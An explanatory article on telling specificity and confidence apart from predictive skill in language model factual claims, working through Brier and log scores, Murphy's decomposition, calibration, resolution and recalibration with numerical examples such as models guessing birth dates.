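# Telling specificity apart from predictive skill in language model claims

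## What is the difference between a detailed, a confident and a skilful claim?

Specificity, confidence and predictive skill are separate properties of factual claims. A specific claim rules out many possibilities. "10 March 1879" is more specific than "1879", which leaves 365 days open. A confident claim carries a high probability, stated or implied. A series of claims, rather than a single claim, shows skill if it scores better against the facts than some simple rule would have. Weather forecasters and statisticians developed ways to measure these properties separately in the decades after 1950. Their methods now matter for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a model can produce an exact date or the words "95% certain" even when it has no information about the matter.

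In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong. Even without knowing the true date, a reader can tell that at most one of the three different answers could be right, so their average chance of being right was at most one in three.

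### One birth date, several answers

When was the economist Mark Bils born? Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, put this question to ChatGPT several times and got 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. The correct date is 1 December 1958. The model apparently had the year and made up the rest. Someone in that position, 95% sure of the year and ignorant of the day, could give any of these answers:

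| Answer | Stated probability | Days left open |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 1958 | 95% | 1 |
| 22 March 1958 | 0.3% | 1 |
| 1958 | 95% | 365 |
| The 1950s | 98% | 3,652 |

Specificity and confidence vary independently in these examples. Two claims name the same day but give it probabilities of 95% and 0.3%, while a third gives 95% to the whole year. Only the 95% claim about the day misstates what the person knows, because 95% spread evenly over 365 days is about 0.3% per day. Confident specificity means making detailed claims with high probabilities that the outcomes do not support.

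The remaining terms have to be judged over many answers, because a date given a 0.3% chance will occasionally be right, and a claim that deserves 95% confidence will still be wrong one time in twenty. Suppose several models each give full birth dates for the same 100 people, and each gets the same 40 dates right. Their answers are equally specific and equally accurate, and the models differ only in the probabilities they attach to them.

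One model assigns 95% to every date, but only 40% of the dates are right. It is very badly calibrated, where calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A second model assigns 40% to every date and is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help a reader decide which dates to trust. A third, more useful model assigns 70% to fifty of the dates, of which 35 are right, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 5 are right. This model is calibrated and also has resolution, meaning that claims given different probabilities are true at different rates.

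Resolution is one measure of discrimination, the ability to tell true cases from false ones. Another is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the two models that never vary their probability and about 0.81 for the model that sorts its dates into two groups. Relabelling those groups as 99% and 60% would not change that model's resolution or AUROC, but it would make its calibration much worse.

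Sharpness is how concentrated or extreme the stated probabilities are, regardless of the outcome. Saying 95% every time is very sharp. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather-forecasting specialists, notes in its guide that a forecast can have sharpness and resolution even when it is wrong.

### Added detail cannot raise probability

If every way for one claim to be true is also a way for another to be true, the first cannot be the more probable. Bar-Hillel and Neter (2012) call this the extension rule. Every day in 1958 lies in 1958, and every day in 1958 lies in the 1950s, so

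P(22 March 1958) ≤ P(1958) ≤ P(the 1950s).

Adding a detail with "and" cannot make a claim more probable, so "born in 1958 in Ohio" is at most as probable as "born in 1958". Tversky and Kahneman (1983) describe this conjunction rule as perhaps the simplest qualitative law of probability. Their article, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, is about how readily people break it because a fuller description can feel more typical than a bare one.

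The rule only compares a claim with a vaguer claim that it implies, given the same information. A specific claim can still be more probable than an unrelated vague one. For most people, Barack Obama's exact birth date, 4 August 1961, is far more probable than a guess at the decade in which a stranger was born. Someone can also become more confident and more specific at once by looking up a birth certificate, because it gives them new information. Even then, the birth year is at least as probable as the exact date.

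Vague claims are easier to get right. "Earth" correctly answers the question of where anybody was born, but Yona and colleagues class it as a trivial answer, one that a person could give from the form of the question without knowing who it concerns. The forecasting group gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, a forecast with high quality and little value. Kalai and colleagues point out the extreme case of a model that makes no errors because it responds "I don't know" to everything.

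People usually answer somewhere between these extremes. In Yona and colleagues' illustration, a parent gives a child's full date of birth, a person with a passing knowledge of a celebrity gives the year or the decade, and someone who has never heard of the person says so. Backing off means replacing a detailed claim with a less specific one that it implies, such as giving the year instead of the full date. Abstention means giving no answer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) presents a method that makes a model back off when its confidence is low. In its experiments on two sets of factual questions, more of the answers were true, but they were less specific. The extension rule doesn't determine how much detail is worth giving up for more true answers, so that trade-off is a matter for separate scores.

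### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Measuring skill requires a score and a reference forecast to compare it with, because a good score alone may only mean that the questions were easy. The usual reference is the base rate, the share of all cases in the set that turn out true, which is 40% for the birth dates above. It is the simplest reference because it uses no information about individual cases. A weather service might instead use "same as yesterday", and someone predicting an election might use a betting market's price.

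The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A claim given a 70% probability scores 0.09 if true and 0.49 if false.

Its main virtue is that exaggeration does not pay. Take a claim whose probability really is 0.7, and let the forecaster state some number q. The expected score is

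0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²,

which is lowest when q is 0.7. Stating 0.95 instead raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to about 0.27. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reserve "strictly proper" for rules under which the true belief is the only best report, as it is here. They trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the general idea back at least to Good in 1952.

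Scoring rules that look reasonable can reward overstated confidence. Suppose the penalty is the plain distance between probability and outcome, rather than its square. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely then expects a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4q for reporting probability q. Reporting 100% gives the lowest expected penalty, 0.30, compared with 0.42 for an honest 70%. Ordinary exam marking, which gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, has a related defect, since a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Kalai and colleagues observe that the resulting bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when an honest answer would be "Sometime in autumn".

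A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, but it cannot make those beliefs accurate. A forecaster who sincerely but wrongly puts the chance of an event at 95% will report 95% and score badly, despite expecting to score well.

Skill is then the improvement in score over the reference. Gneiting and Raftery give the standard formula, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible, so that a perfect forecast gets 1, the reference gets 0 and anything worse than the reference is negative. Applied to the 100 birth dates, with the base rate as reference:

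| Probabilities attached to the 100 dates | Brier score | Skill over base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for all | 0.54 | −1.26 |
| 40% for all | 0.24 | 0 |
| 70% for one half, 10% for the other | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 99% and 60% for the same two halves | 0.32 | −0.32 |

The model in the last line, which labels its two groups 99% and 60%, can tell good dates from bad exactly as well as the model that labels them 70% and 10%, yet it scores worse than someone who repeats the base rate. Its numbers contain real information, but anyone who takes them at face value would be better off ignoring them. Splitting the score into parts shows whether a poor score comes from bad labels or missing information.

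### From rain forecasts to a general principle

The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier wanted a way to check forecasts that would not encourage "hedging" or "playing the system", which meant predicting whatever would score well instead of what the forecaster expected. He worked through ten actual rain forecasts, made for occasions on which it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19, while stating a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42 (Brier's original scale runs from 0 to 2, so these are double the modern values). The forecasts therefore had a skill of about 0.55, though ten cases are far too few to prove much.

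Brier also noted that the base rate is known exactly only in hindsight. A forecaster relying on past climate might have said 20% each time and would have scored 0.44. Getting the overall frequency right therefore improves the score slightly, even when the forecaster cannot tell one day from another. Brier thought that people who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would learn, after a little experience with the score, that they were fooling nobody but themselves. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, reported in 1950, he found that rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose but that the forecaster needed to adjust the scale, which means the forecasts showed discrimination but poor calibration.

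Calibration alone is a weak test, as *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) showed with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number representing the current state of the atmosphere, then drew an outcome from a bell curve with variance 1 centred on that number. An ideal forecaster knew the current state and predicted that curve. A "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run pattern and issued the same wider curve, with variance 2, every time. Both passed the standard check, under which a tenth of outcomes should fall below the forecast's 10th percentile, half below its median, and so on. Two forecasters with built-in errors also passed, or came so close that their charts looked the same.

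Their remedy was to maximize sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring the most concentrated forecasts among those whose probabilities match the observed frequencies. Calibration comes first because sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can increase it by stating more extreme probabilities. Calibration also depends on the outcomes, so a forecaster can't achieve it just by sounding more certain. When a forecaster is calibrated, the stated probabilities can spread out only if the observed frequencies do, so sharpness and resolution are equivalent.

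Gneiting and colleagues offered the principle as a conjecture. Pohle (2020) reports in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* that Tsyplakov later proved it for forecasts that are perfectly calibrated at every level they state, but doubted its practical use because real forecasts seldom are. Pohle proposes a broader version without this requirement, in which forecasters try to increase resolution and reduce miscalibration together. The broader version is the safer guide for language models, whose calibration we can't take for granted, because a sharp answer from a model of unknown calibration is not evidence that the answer is informative.

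### Stated probabilities and plain prose

These calculations all require a probability. Language models sometimes give one, as when a user asks how likely a bill is to pass and gets "70%". Scoring that answer takes only a clear question and a known outcome. Most output is prose, which may contain hedges such as "probably" or be a flat assertion, so someone has to decide what probability the words express before scoring it.

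In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a probability of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came that year. The estimate's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.04 if the phrase meant 20% and 0.64 if it meant 80%, so the wording alone doesn't determine whether the forecast was good or bad.

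Researchers now try to fill the gap by asking readers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences and trained a small program to turn such sentences into scores from 0 to 100. Its typical error was about 7 points, roughly half that of GPT-5 when asked for a number. But they discarded ratings far from the average before training, and their test set kept only 1,622 of the original 10,000 sentences. This filtering made the target cleaner, partly by removing the kind of disagreement among readers that startled Kent.

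Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase might convey. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language, and some readers gave ranges for the same phrase that did not overlap. Japanese readers took confident phrases to convey less confidence than most other readers did. Assigning a single number to "probably" is therefore a simplification, and a calibration figure based on that number depends on which number was chosen.

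Flat assertions are even harder to score. Treating "Bils was born on 22 March 1958" as a 100% claim gives the model the maximum penalty if the date is wrong, though it never stated a probability. An evaluator can estimate one from the probabilities the model computes for its own words or from how often repeated answers agree, but the reader of the sentence sees neither. A paragraph may also contain a dozen claims of differing detail, which an evaluator must separate before checking them, and the model has chosen which claims to make. Evaluators also need a rule for scoring "I don't know". Tao and colleagues count it as zero confidence when they measure discrimination and leave it out when they measure calibration error, so a model that starts declining hard questions can shift both figures without getting any more answers right.

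## How does splitting a score reveal skill?

Two of the models in the birth-date example scored worse than the base rate, although one of them could tell right dates from wrong ones and the other could not. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published an identity that separates bad labels from missing information:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The reliability term is the part of the score caused by stated probabilities that don't match how often the claims are true, so zero is best. Resolution is how much a forecaster lowers the score by sorting claims into groups that are mostly true and groups that are mostly false. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every forecaster who judges the same claims.

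### Murphy's identity, step by step

We sort the claims into groups by stated probability, so all the 70% claims go into one group and all the 10% claims into another. There are N claims in total, and a fraction b of them, the base rate, are true. Group k contains n_k claims with stated probability p_k, and a fraction t_k of them are true. Each claim's outcome y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

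Within one group, every error p_k − y is the sum of two gaps, p_k − t_k and t_k − y. Squaring the sum gives the two squared gaps plus a cross term, which averages to zero because the outcomes in the group average t_k. The first gap is the same for every claim in the group. The square of the second averages t_k(1 − t_k), which is the variance of a set of ones and zeros in which a fraction t_k are ones. The group's average squared error is therefore

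(p_k − t_k)² + t_k(1 − t_k).

Averaging this over all groups, in proportion to their size, gives a two-part split, which Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, credits to a 1963 paper by the meteorologist Frederick Sanders. Murphy divided the second part again. The group frequencies t_k average b, so the average of t_k² is b² plus the average of (t_k − b)². It follows that the average of t_k(1 − t_k) is b(1 − b) minus the average of (t_k − b)². Putting the pieces together,

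Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − t_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(t_k − b)² + b(1 − b).

| Term | Formula | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − t_k)² | Gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | 0 (best) to 1 |
| Resolution | Σ (n_k/N)(t_k − b)² | Spread of the observed frequencies around the base rate | 0 to b(1 − b) (best) |
| Uncertainty | b(1 − b) | Variance of the outcomes | 0 to 0.25 |

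Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter way to derive the same terms from three Brier scores: one for the original forecasts, one for the forecasts with every p_k replaced by t_k, and one for forecasting the base rate every time.

- Reliability = original score − relabelled score
- Resolution = base-rate score − relabelled score
- Uncertainty = base-rate score

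For the birth-date model that used the labels 99% and 60%, these scores are 0.317, 0.15 and 0.24. Its reliability term is 0.167 and its resolution is 0.09. Relabelling the model that always stated 95% changes every label to 40%, the base rate. Its resolution is zero, so no relabelling would give it any skill.

Subtracting the original score from the base-rate score leaves resolution minus reliability, so a forecaster beats the base rate only if resolution is larger than reliability.

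Siegert also applied the split to a climate model's yearly forecasts of European summer temperatures, made one to three months ahead. Each forecast gave the probability that the summer would be warmer than the one before, as it was in 16 of the 27 years. With the forecasts in five groups, reliability was 0.02, resolution 0.125 and uncertainty 0.24, for a Brier score of 0.14. All eight summers in the top group, where the average forecast was 89%, were warmer. More than half of the reliability term came from a group of four summers, where the average forecast was 54% but only one summer was warmer. Groups this small give rough estimates, and fitting a smooth curve to the frequencies instead halved the reliability term.

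The uncertainty term matters when forecasters face different questions. In an example from Yates, one diagnostician has a Brier score of 0.13 and another has 0.23, where lower is better, but 10% of the first one's patients have the disease, compared with 45% of the second one's. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.09 on the first set of patients and about 0.25 on the second, so the first diagnostician did worse than the base rate and the second did slightly better. A language model writing prose can lower its uncertainty term by making claims that are nearly always true, since a base rate of 99% gives an uncertainty of about 0.01.

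### Four forecasters

Suppose half of a large set of claims are true. Forecaster A gives every claim a 50% probability. Forecasters B, C and D each give one high probability to half of the claims and one low probability to the other half.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Share true in each group | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill over base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
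| B | 90%, 10% | 50%, 50% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.41 | −0.64 |
| C | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| D | 95%, 5% | 80%, 20% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.27 |

Uncertainty is 0.25 throughout. B has no information, so its choice between 90% and 10% is effectively random. Half of its forecasts lean the right way and score 0.01 each, while the other half lean the wrong way and score 0.81 each, for an average of 0.41. A has no information either, but it scores far better because its forecasts reflect that.

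C leans the right way on 80% of claims, with a penalty of 0.04 on each, and the wrong way on the rest, with a penalty of 0.64 on each, for an average of 0.16. D has the same information as C but exaggerates it. The exaggeration adds 0.0225 to the average penalty, a quarter of the 0.09 that the information removes, so D still beats the base rate comfortably.

Anyone who saw only the stated probabilities would probably rank D as the most decisive, followed by B, C and A. The order by Brier score is C, D, A, B.

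### Spread that the outcomes do not support

The variance of the stated probabilities, Var(F), is one measure of sharpness. It is 0 for A, 0.16 for B, 0.09 for C and 0.2025 for D. B's forecasts vary more than C's, but B has no resolution.

Variance and resolution coincide when the forecaster is calibrated. In that case p_k equals t_k in every group, so the stated probabilities average b and

Var(F) = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − b)² = Σ (n_k/N)(t_k − b)² = resolution.

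C meets this condition, since its variance and resolution are both 0.09. When the variance is larger than the resolution, the stated probabilities differ by more than the outcomes justify, and the gap between variance and resolution measures the unjustified confidence. The gap is 0.16 for B, whose entire spread is unjustified, and about 0.11 for D.

This test works in only one direction. A forecaster with C's information who said 60% and 40% would have a variance of 0.01 and a resolution of 0.09, so variance below resolution is a sign of underconfidence. Equality doesn't prove calibration either. If C said 20% when the true figure was 80%, and 80% when it was 20%, variance and resolution would both still be 0.09, but reliability would rise to 0.36.

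### The covariance form

Yates split the Brier score in a way that needs no groups. Let F be the stated probability and Y the outcome. The mean of (F − Y)² is the variance of F − Y plus the square of its mean, and expanding the variance gives

Brier score = Var(Y) + Var(F) + (mean F − mean Y)² − 2 Cov(F, Y).

Var(Y) is Murphy's uncertainty term. The squared difference of the means is the overall bias, which would be large for a forecaster who consistently overestimated the chance of rain. The covariance measures how much the stated probabilities rise and fall with the outcomes.

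| Forecaster | Var(Y) | Var(F) | Bias squared | 2 Cov(F, Y) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.1825 |

B's 90% and 10% average to the base rate of 50%, so B has no bias and would pass an evaluator who compared only the averages. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) call this lack of bias global balance and note that it is much weaker than calibration.

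In the second-to-last column, D's covariance is higher than C's even though the two have the same information, because covariance grows when a forecaster spreads its forecasts further apart. D's wider spread adds 0.09 to the covariance term and 0.1125 to the variance, and the net loss of 0.0225 is D's reliability term. Covariance is therefore a sound measure of information only when compared with the variance of the forecasts, which it equals when the forecaster is calibrated.

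Yates had 38 students and academics predict 20 college basketball games, of which the home team won 13. Their forecasts had an average variance of 0.038, but their covariance with the results averaged only about 0.017, so more than half of the variance had no matching covariance. Only nine of the 38 beat a constant forecast of 65%, and fifteen would have done better by saying 50% every time. Participants also rated their knowledge of the teams. They gave forecasts well away from 50% when they felt knowledgeable, but their ratings had almost no correlation with their scores.

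In the covariance formula, Var(F) counts against the forecaster, which seems to recommend saying the same thing every time. Yates's own advice was to keep the variance as low as possible without giving up covariance. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, tries to make the point clearer by regrouping the formula. With σ for standard deviation,

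Brier score = (σ_F − σ_Y)² + 2(σ_F σ_Y − Cov(F, Y)) + (mean F − mean Y)².

None of the three terms can be negative, and all are zero only for a perfect forecaster. The first term is smallest when the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes do, and Hebling Vieira recommends matching the two. This is right for someone who can foresee everything but, taken alone, is poor advice for anyone else, as the four forecasters show. The first term is 0.04 for the calibrated C, higher than the 0.01 for the ignorant B and the 0.0025 for the exaggerating D. With C's information, the best forecast variance is 0.09, well below the outcomes' variance of 0.25.

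### The same split for the log score

In the other widely used proper scoring rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is in bits. An 80% forecast receives a penalty of 0.32 bits if the claim is true and 2.32 bits if it is false, while a 50% forecast receives one bit either way.

In group k, the average penalty is

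−t_k log p_k − (1 − t_k) log(1 − p_k) = H(t_k) + KL(t_k ‖ p_k).

H(t) = −t log t − (1 − t) log(1 − t) is the entropy, the penalty that remains even with the right label. The second piece, KL(t ‖ p) = t log(t/p) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − p)), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra penalty for stating p when the frequency is t. Someone repeating the base rate pays H(b) on average. The difference between H(b) and the average of H(t_k) is the mutual information between forecast and outcome, the average amount by which seeing the forecast reduces uncertainty about the outcome. So

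expected gain over the base rate = mutual information − average KL(t_k ‖ p_k).

Mutual information corresponds to resolution, and the divergence corresponds to reliability. Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010) call the first correct information and the second wrong information in *Why hydrological forecasts should be evaluated using information theory*.

| Forecaster | Mutual information (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Gain over base rate (bits) |
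|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| C | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

D's exaggeration loses a quarter of the available gain under the Brier score and nearly three quarters under the log score. The two rules disagree more as the labels become more extreme. With labels of 99% and 1%, D's Brier score would be 0.196, still better than the base rate's, but its log score would be 0.34 bits worse than the base rate's. With labels of 100% and 0%, D's Brier score would be 0.20, the same as that of a timid forecaster who has the same information but uses labels of 60% and 40%. Under the log score, the timid forecaster gains about 0.15 bits over the base rate, while D would get an infinite penalty for a single wrong forecast.

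Researchers disagree about whether the log score should penalise an error made with certainty this severely. Yates preferred the Brier score because one such error makes the average log score infinite, regardless of the other forecasts. Weijs and colleagues accept the infinite penalty. In their view, the fault lies with forecasts stated without probabilities, such as "the flow will be 200 cubic metres per second". People who use these forecasts allow for some error, so a flow of 210 would not surprise them much, but they have to guess how much error to allow for. The forecast cannot be tested until someone supplies the missing probabilities.

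The same difficulty arises when a language model asserts something without giving a probability. Under the log score, an evaluator who treats such assertions as 99% claims gives each false one a penalty of 6.6 bits, and an evaluator who treats them as 99.9% claims gives it 10 bits. Under the Brier score the penalties are 0.98 and 0.998, so the choice hardly matters. The Brier score is therefore safer when the evaluator has had to guess the probability, and the log score is more revealing when the model stated it and a user might act on the difference between 99% and 99.9%.

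Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits into uncertainty, resolution and reliability, with its own entropy and divergence in place of the squares or logarithms. But different scores can rank forecasters differently on resolution. A rival forecaster might be certain and correct on 30% of the claims and say 50% for the rest. Like C, this rival is calibrated. C has the better Brier score (0.16 against 0.175, where lower is better), but the rival has the better log score, with mutual information of 0.30 bits against C's 0.28. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, construct a similar reversal between the Brier score and another bounded rule. Which forecaster is more useful depends on whether a reader wants certainty about a few claims or moderately informative forecasts for all of them.

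### Resolution does not depend on the labels

The formula for resolution uses the observed frequencies and the group sizes. The stated probabilities only determine which claims are grouped together. Yates illustrates this with two market analysts who always give a share either a 20% or a 70% chance of rising. Analyst A is calibrated. Analyst B's shares always rise after a 20% forecast and never rise after a 70% forecast.

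If each analyst uses the two numbers equally often, A has a Brier score of 0.185 and B has 0.565, much worse than saying 50% every time. Yet B's resolution is 0.25, the maximum, and A's is only about 0.06. An investor who followed B's forecasts without knowing B's record would lose heavily, but one who knew it could make a lot of money by betting against them.

High resolution thus means that the forecasts contain usable information for someone who knows how to read them. Unlike resolution, covariance and AUROC show whether events happen more often when the forecasts are higher. B's forecasts have a negative covariance with the outcomes and an AUROC of 0, the worst possible value. An evaluation that reports resolution should also report one of these measures.

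Resolution does not depend on the labels, so one can compute it even when the answers are not numbers, as Yates notes. Someone analyzing a model's prose could put claims marked "probably" in one group, claims marked "possibly" in another and flat assertions in a third, then count how many in each were true. This avoids the problem Kent had with "serious possibility", because only the reliability term needs a number for each phrase.

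### Recalibration repairs labels and adds no information

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with another, using a fixed rule that is usually learned from past outcomes. One common rule, temperature scaling, multiplies every forecast's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by the same number. Multiplying D's log-odds by 0.47 turns 95% and 5% into 80% and 20%, which makes D identical to C. The best multiplier for B is zero, which turns 90% and 10% into 50% and makes B identical to A.

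No rule of this kind could turn B into C. If the rule gives each old label its own new label, the groups stay the same, and so does the resolution. If it gives two old labels the same new one, their groups merge. The merged group's frequency is the weighted average of the two, which is no further from the base rate than they were on average, so resolution stays the same or falls. Bröcker proved the corresponding result for all strictly proper scores. The best forecast that can be computed from the original one replaces each label with its observed frequency, and its resolution is no higher than the original's.

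Practical methods usually correct even less than this, because they preserve the order of the forecasts. That is sensible for D, but it doesn't help with Analyst B, whose forecasts are inverted. Such methods can flatten B's forecasts to the base rate, but only a rule that swaps high and low forecasts would recover the information in them.

A forecaster can also lose information before stating a probability. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe a forecaster who says 50% for every case, when the event has a 90% chance in half the cases and a 10% chance in the other half. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Forecasting 90% and 10% would score 0.09, so saying 50% every time worsens the score by 0.16. Murphy's split cannot distinguish this forecaster from one who had no evidence, since both have zero resolution. Recalibration cannot recover the loss because every case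 has the same forecast, so the forecaster has to go back to the evidence and forecast the two kinds of case differently.

Calibration, by contrast, requires no knowledge of the subject. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a procedure can become calibrated in the long run whatever the outcomes are. Foster and Hart study a procedure that combines this with an expert's knowledge. It relies on the expert to sort cases into groups, and its forecast for each case is the average of past outcomes in that case's group. Over time, for a broad class of proper scoring rules, it scores as well as the expert would with the ideal forecast for each group.

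Experiments with people fit this division. Yates reports that when Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people in 1980 with feedback on both terms, reliability improved and resolution stayed about the same. The trainers had explained only reliability in detail, so the result doesn't prove that resolution can't be trained. Yates thought people would need different evidence, or a different way of using it, to improve resolution, because feedback alone mainly teaches them which numbers to write down.

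*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) used Murphy's terms with a 50% base rate, so its figures can be compared with those of the four forecasters above. Three hundred novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They then practised while seeing the predictions of a neural network that was right 94% of the time, and finally worked alone. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, which lowered the network's reliability term from 0.036 to 0.005 without changing its accuracy. A third saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

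The people who saw the cautious probabilities improved their reliability from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups barely changed. Their resolution also rose, from 0.058 to about 0.068, but the researchers could not distinguish that rise from the changes in the other groups. Combining the terms gives a Brier score of about 0.255 before and 0.223 after. These novices started slightly worse than someone who says 50% every time and ended with modest skill, and about two thirds of the improvement came from better reliability. They seem to have copied the network's general level of caution without learning which cells called for more of it.

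The distinction also affects how engineers train classifiers. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) measured an image classifier's score before and after recalibration as it trained. The recalibrated score, which reflects only the information in the predictions, was best at a different point in training than the calibration error. Stopping when the total score was best therefore left both the recalibrated score and the calibration error worse than they could have been. They propose stopping when the recalibrated score is best, then recalibrating the classifier's probabilities.

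In weather forecasting, resolution is usually the larger concern. Yates cites Sanders's findings that removing all miscalibration would not have improved forecasts much, and that four-day forecasts were worse than next-day forecasts mainly because their resolution was lower. Language models may not follow the same pattern, because weather forecasters get prompt feedback on nearly everything they predict.

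### "Sharpness" and "refinement" in other work

Authors use the same words for different quantities, so anyone comparing published figures should check the formulas. The difference is clearest with B, who says 90% or 10% at random.

| Quantity | Value for B | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of observed frequencies between groups | 0 | "Resolution" for Siegert; "sharpness" for Berta and colleagues |
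| Outcome variance remaining within groups (uncertainty − resolution) | 0.25 | "Refinement" for Foster and Hart; "refinement error" for Berta and colleagues; "sharpness" for Hebling Vieira; "Sanders resolution" for Yates |
| Variance of the stated probabilities | 0.16 | "Refinement" for Hebling Vieira; one measure of sharpness as Gneiting and colleagues use the word |

B's "sharpness" is thus 0, 0.25 or 0.16, depending on whose definition is used. High sharpness is good under Berta and colleagues' definition, bad under Hebling Vieira's, and good under Gneiting and colleagues' only if the forecasts are calibrated. The name "reliability" can also mislead, because the most reliable forecaster has the lowest reliability term. Weijs and colleagues remark that "unreliability" would be more accurate.

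## When does the split mislead?

Murphy's identity is exact for forecasters who use a few fixed labels, such as 90% and 10%. Language models and image classifiers often produce thousands of different probabilities, and a value such as 71.3% may appear only once. If each claim forms its own group, every group is either 100% true or 0% true. Resolution then reaches its maximum, b(1 − b), whatever the forecaster knows, and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score. An evaluator therefore has to pool claims with similar probabilities, and both terms depend on how the claims are pooled.

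### Bins and small samples

The usual method sorts the probabilities into bins of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and represents each bin by its average forecast. The split then ignores differences within a bin. If a forecaster's 79% claims come true more often than its 71% claims, that difference doesn't count when both fall into the same bin. The three terms also no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008) introduced two extra terms, for variation within bins, to close the gap. The gap can be small. In *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, Siegert (2013) split ten years of daily temperature forecasts for Dresden into ten bins, and the three terms added up to 0.0875, compared with an actual score of 0.0868.

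With less data, the number of bins matters much more. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted observed frequencies against stated probabilities for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. The plots looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

Small samples also produce resolution by chance. Suppose a forecaster with no information scatters 100 claims evenly over ten bins, and each claim has a 50% chance of being true. A bin of ten claims should contain five true ones, but some bins will contain three and others seven. With K bins and N claims, the expected resolution is

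b(1 − b) × (K − 1)/N = 0.25 × 9/100 = 0.0225,

which is a quarter of the resolution of forecaster C, who really could tell true claims from false ones. With 10,000 claims it would be about 0.0002.

Suppose someone acted on this apparent resolution by replacing each bin's label with its observed frequency. The expected score on the same 100 claims would fall to 0.225. On new claims, those labels would score 0.275 on average, worse than saying 50% every time, because they fit chance variation in the first sample. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) finds more generally that a split computed from a sample overstates how much recalibration could improve the score.

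Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, worked out the direction of these errors. The standard method overestimates the reliability term, so a calibrated forecaster looks miscalibrated, and it underestimates uncertainty. Resolution can err either way. It is usually too high, but it can be too low when an excellent forecaster uses few groups and nearly all the claims in each group turn out the same way. They proved that no method can remove the bias completely, and proposed a correction that reduces it. Let s_k² = n_k t_k(1 − t_k)/(n_k − 1), an estimate of the variance of the outcomes in group k. The corrected terms are

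- Reliability − (1/N) Σ s_k²
- Resolution − (1/N) Σ s_k² + b(1 − b)/(N − 1)
- Uncertainty + b(1 − b)/(N − 1)

The sums skip groups with only one claim. The changes cancel, so the total score stays the same.

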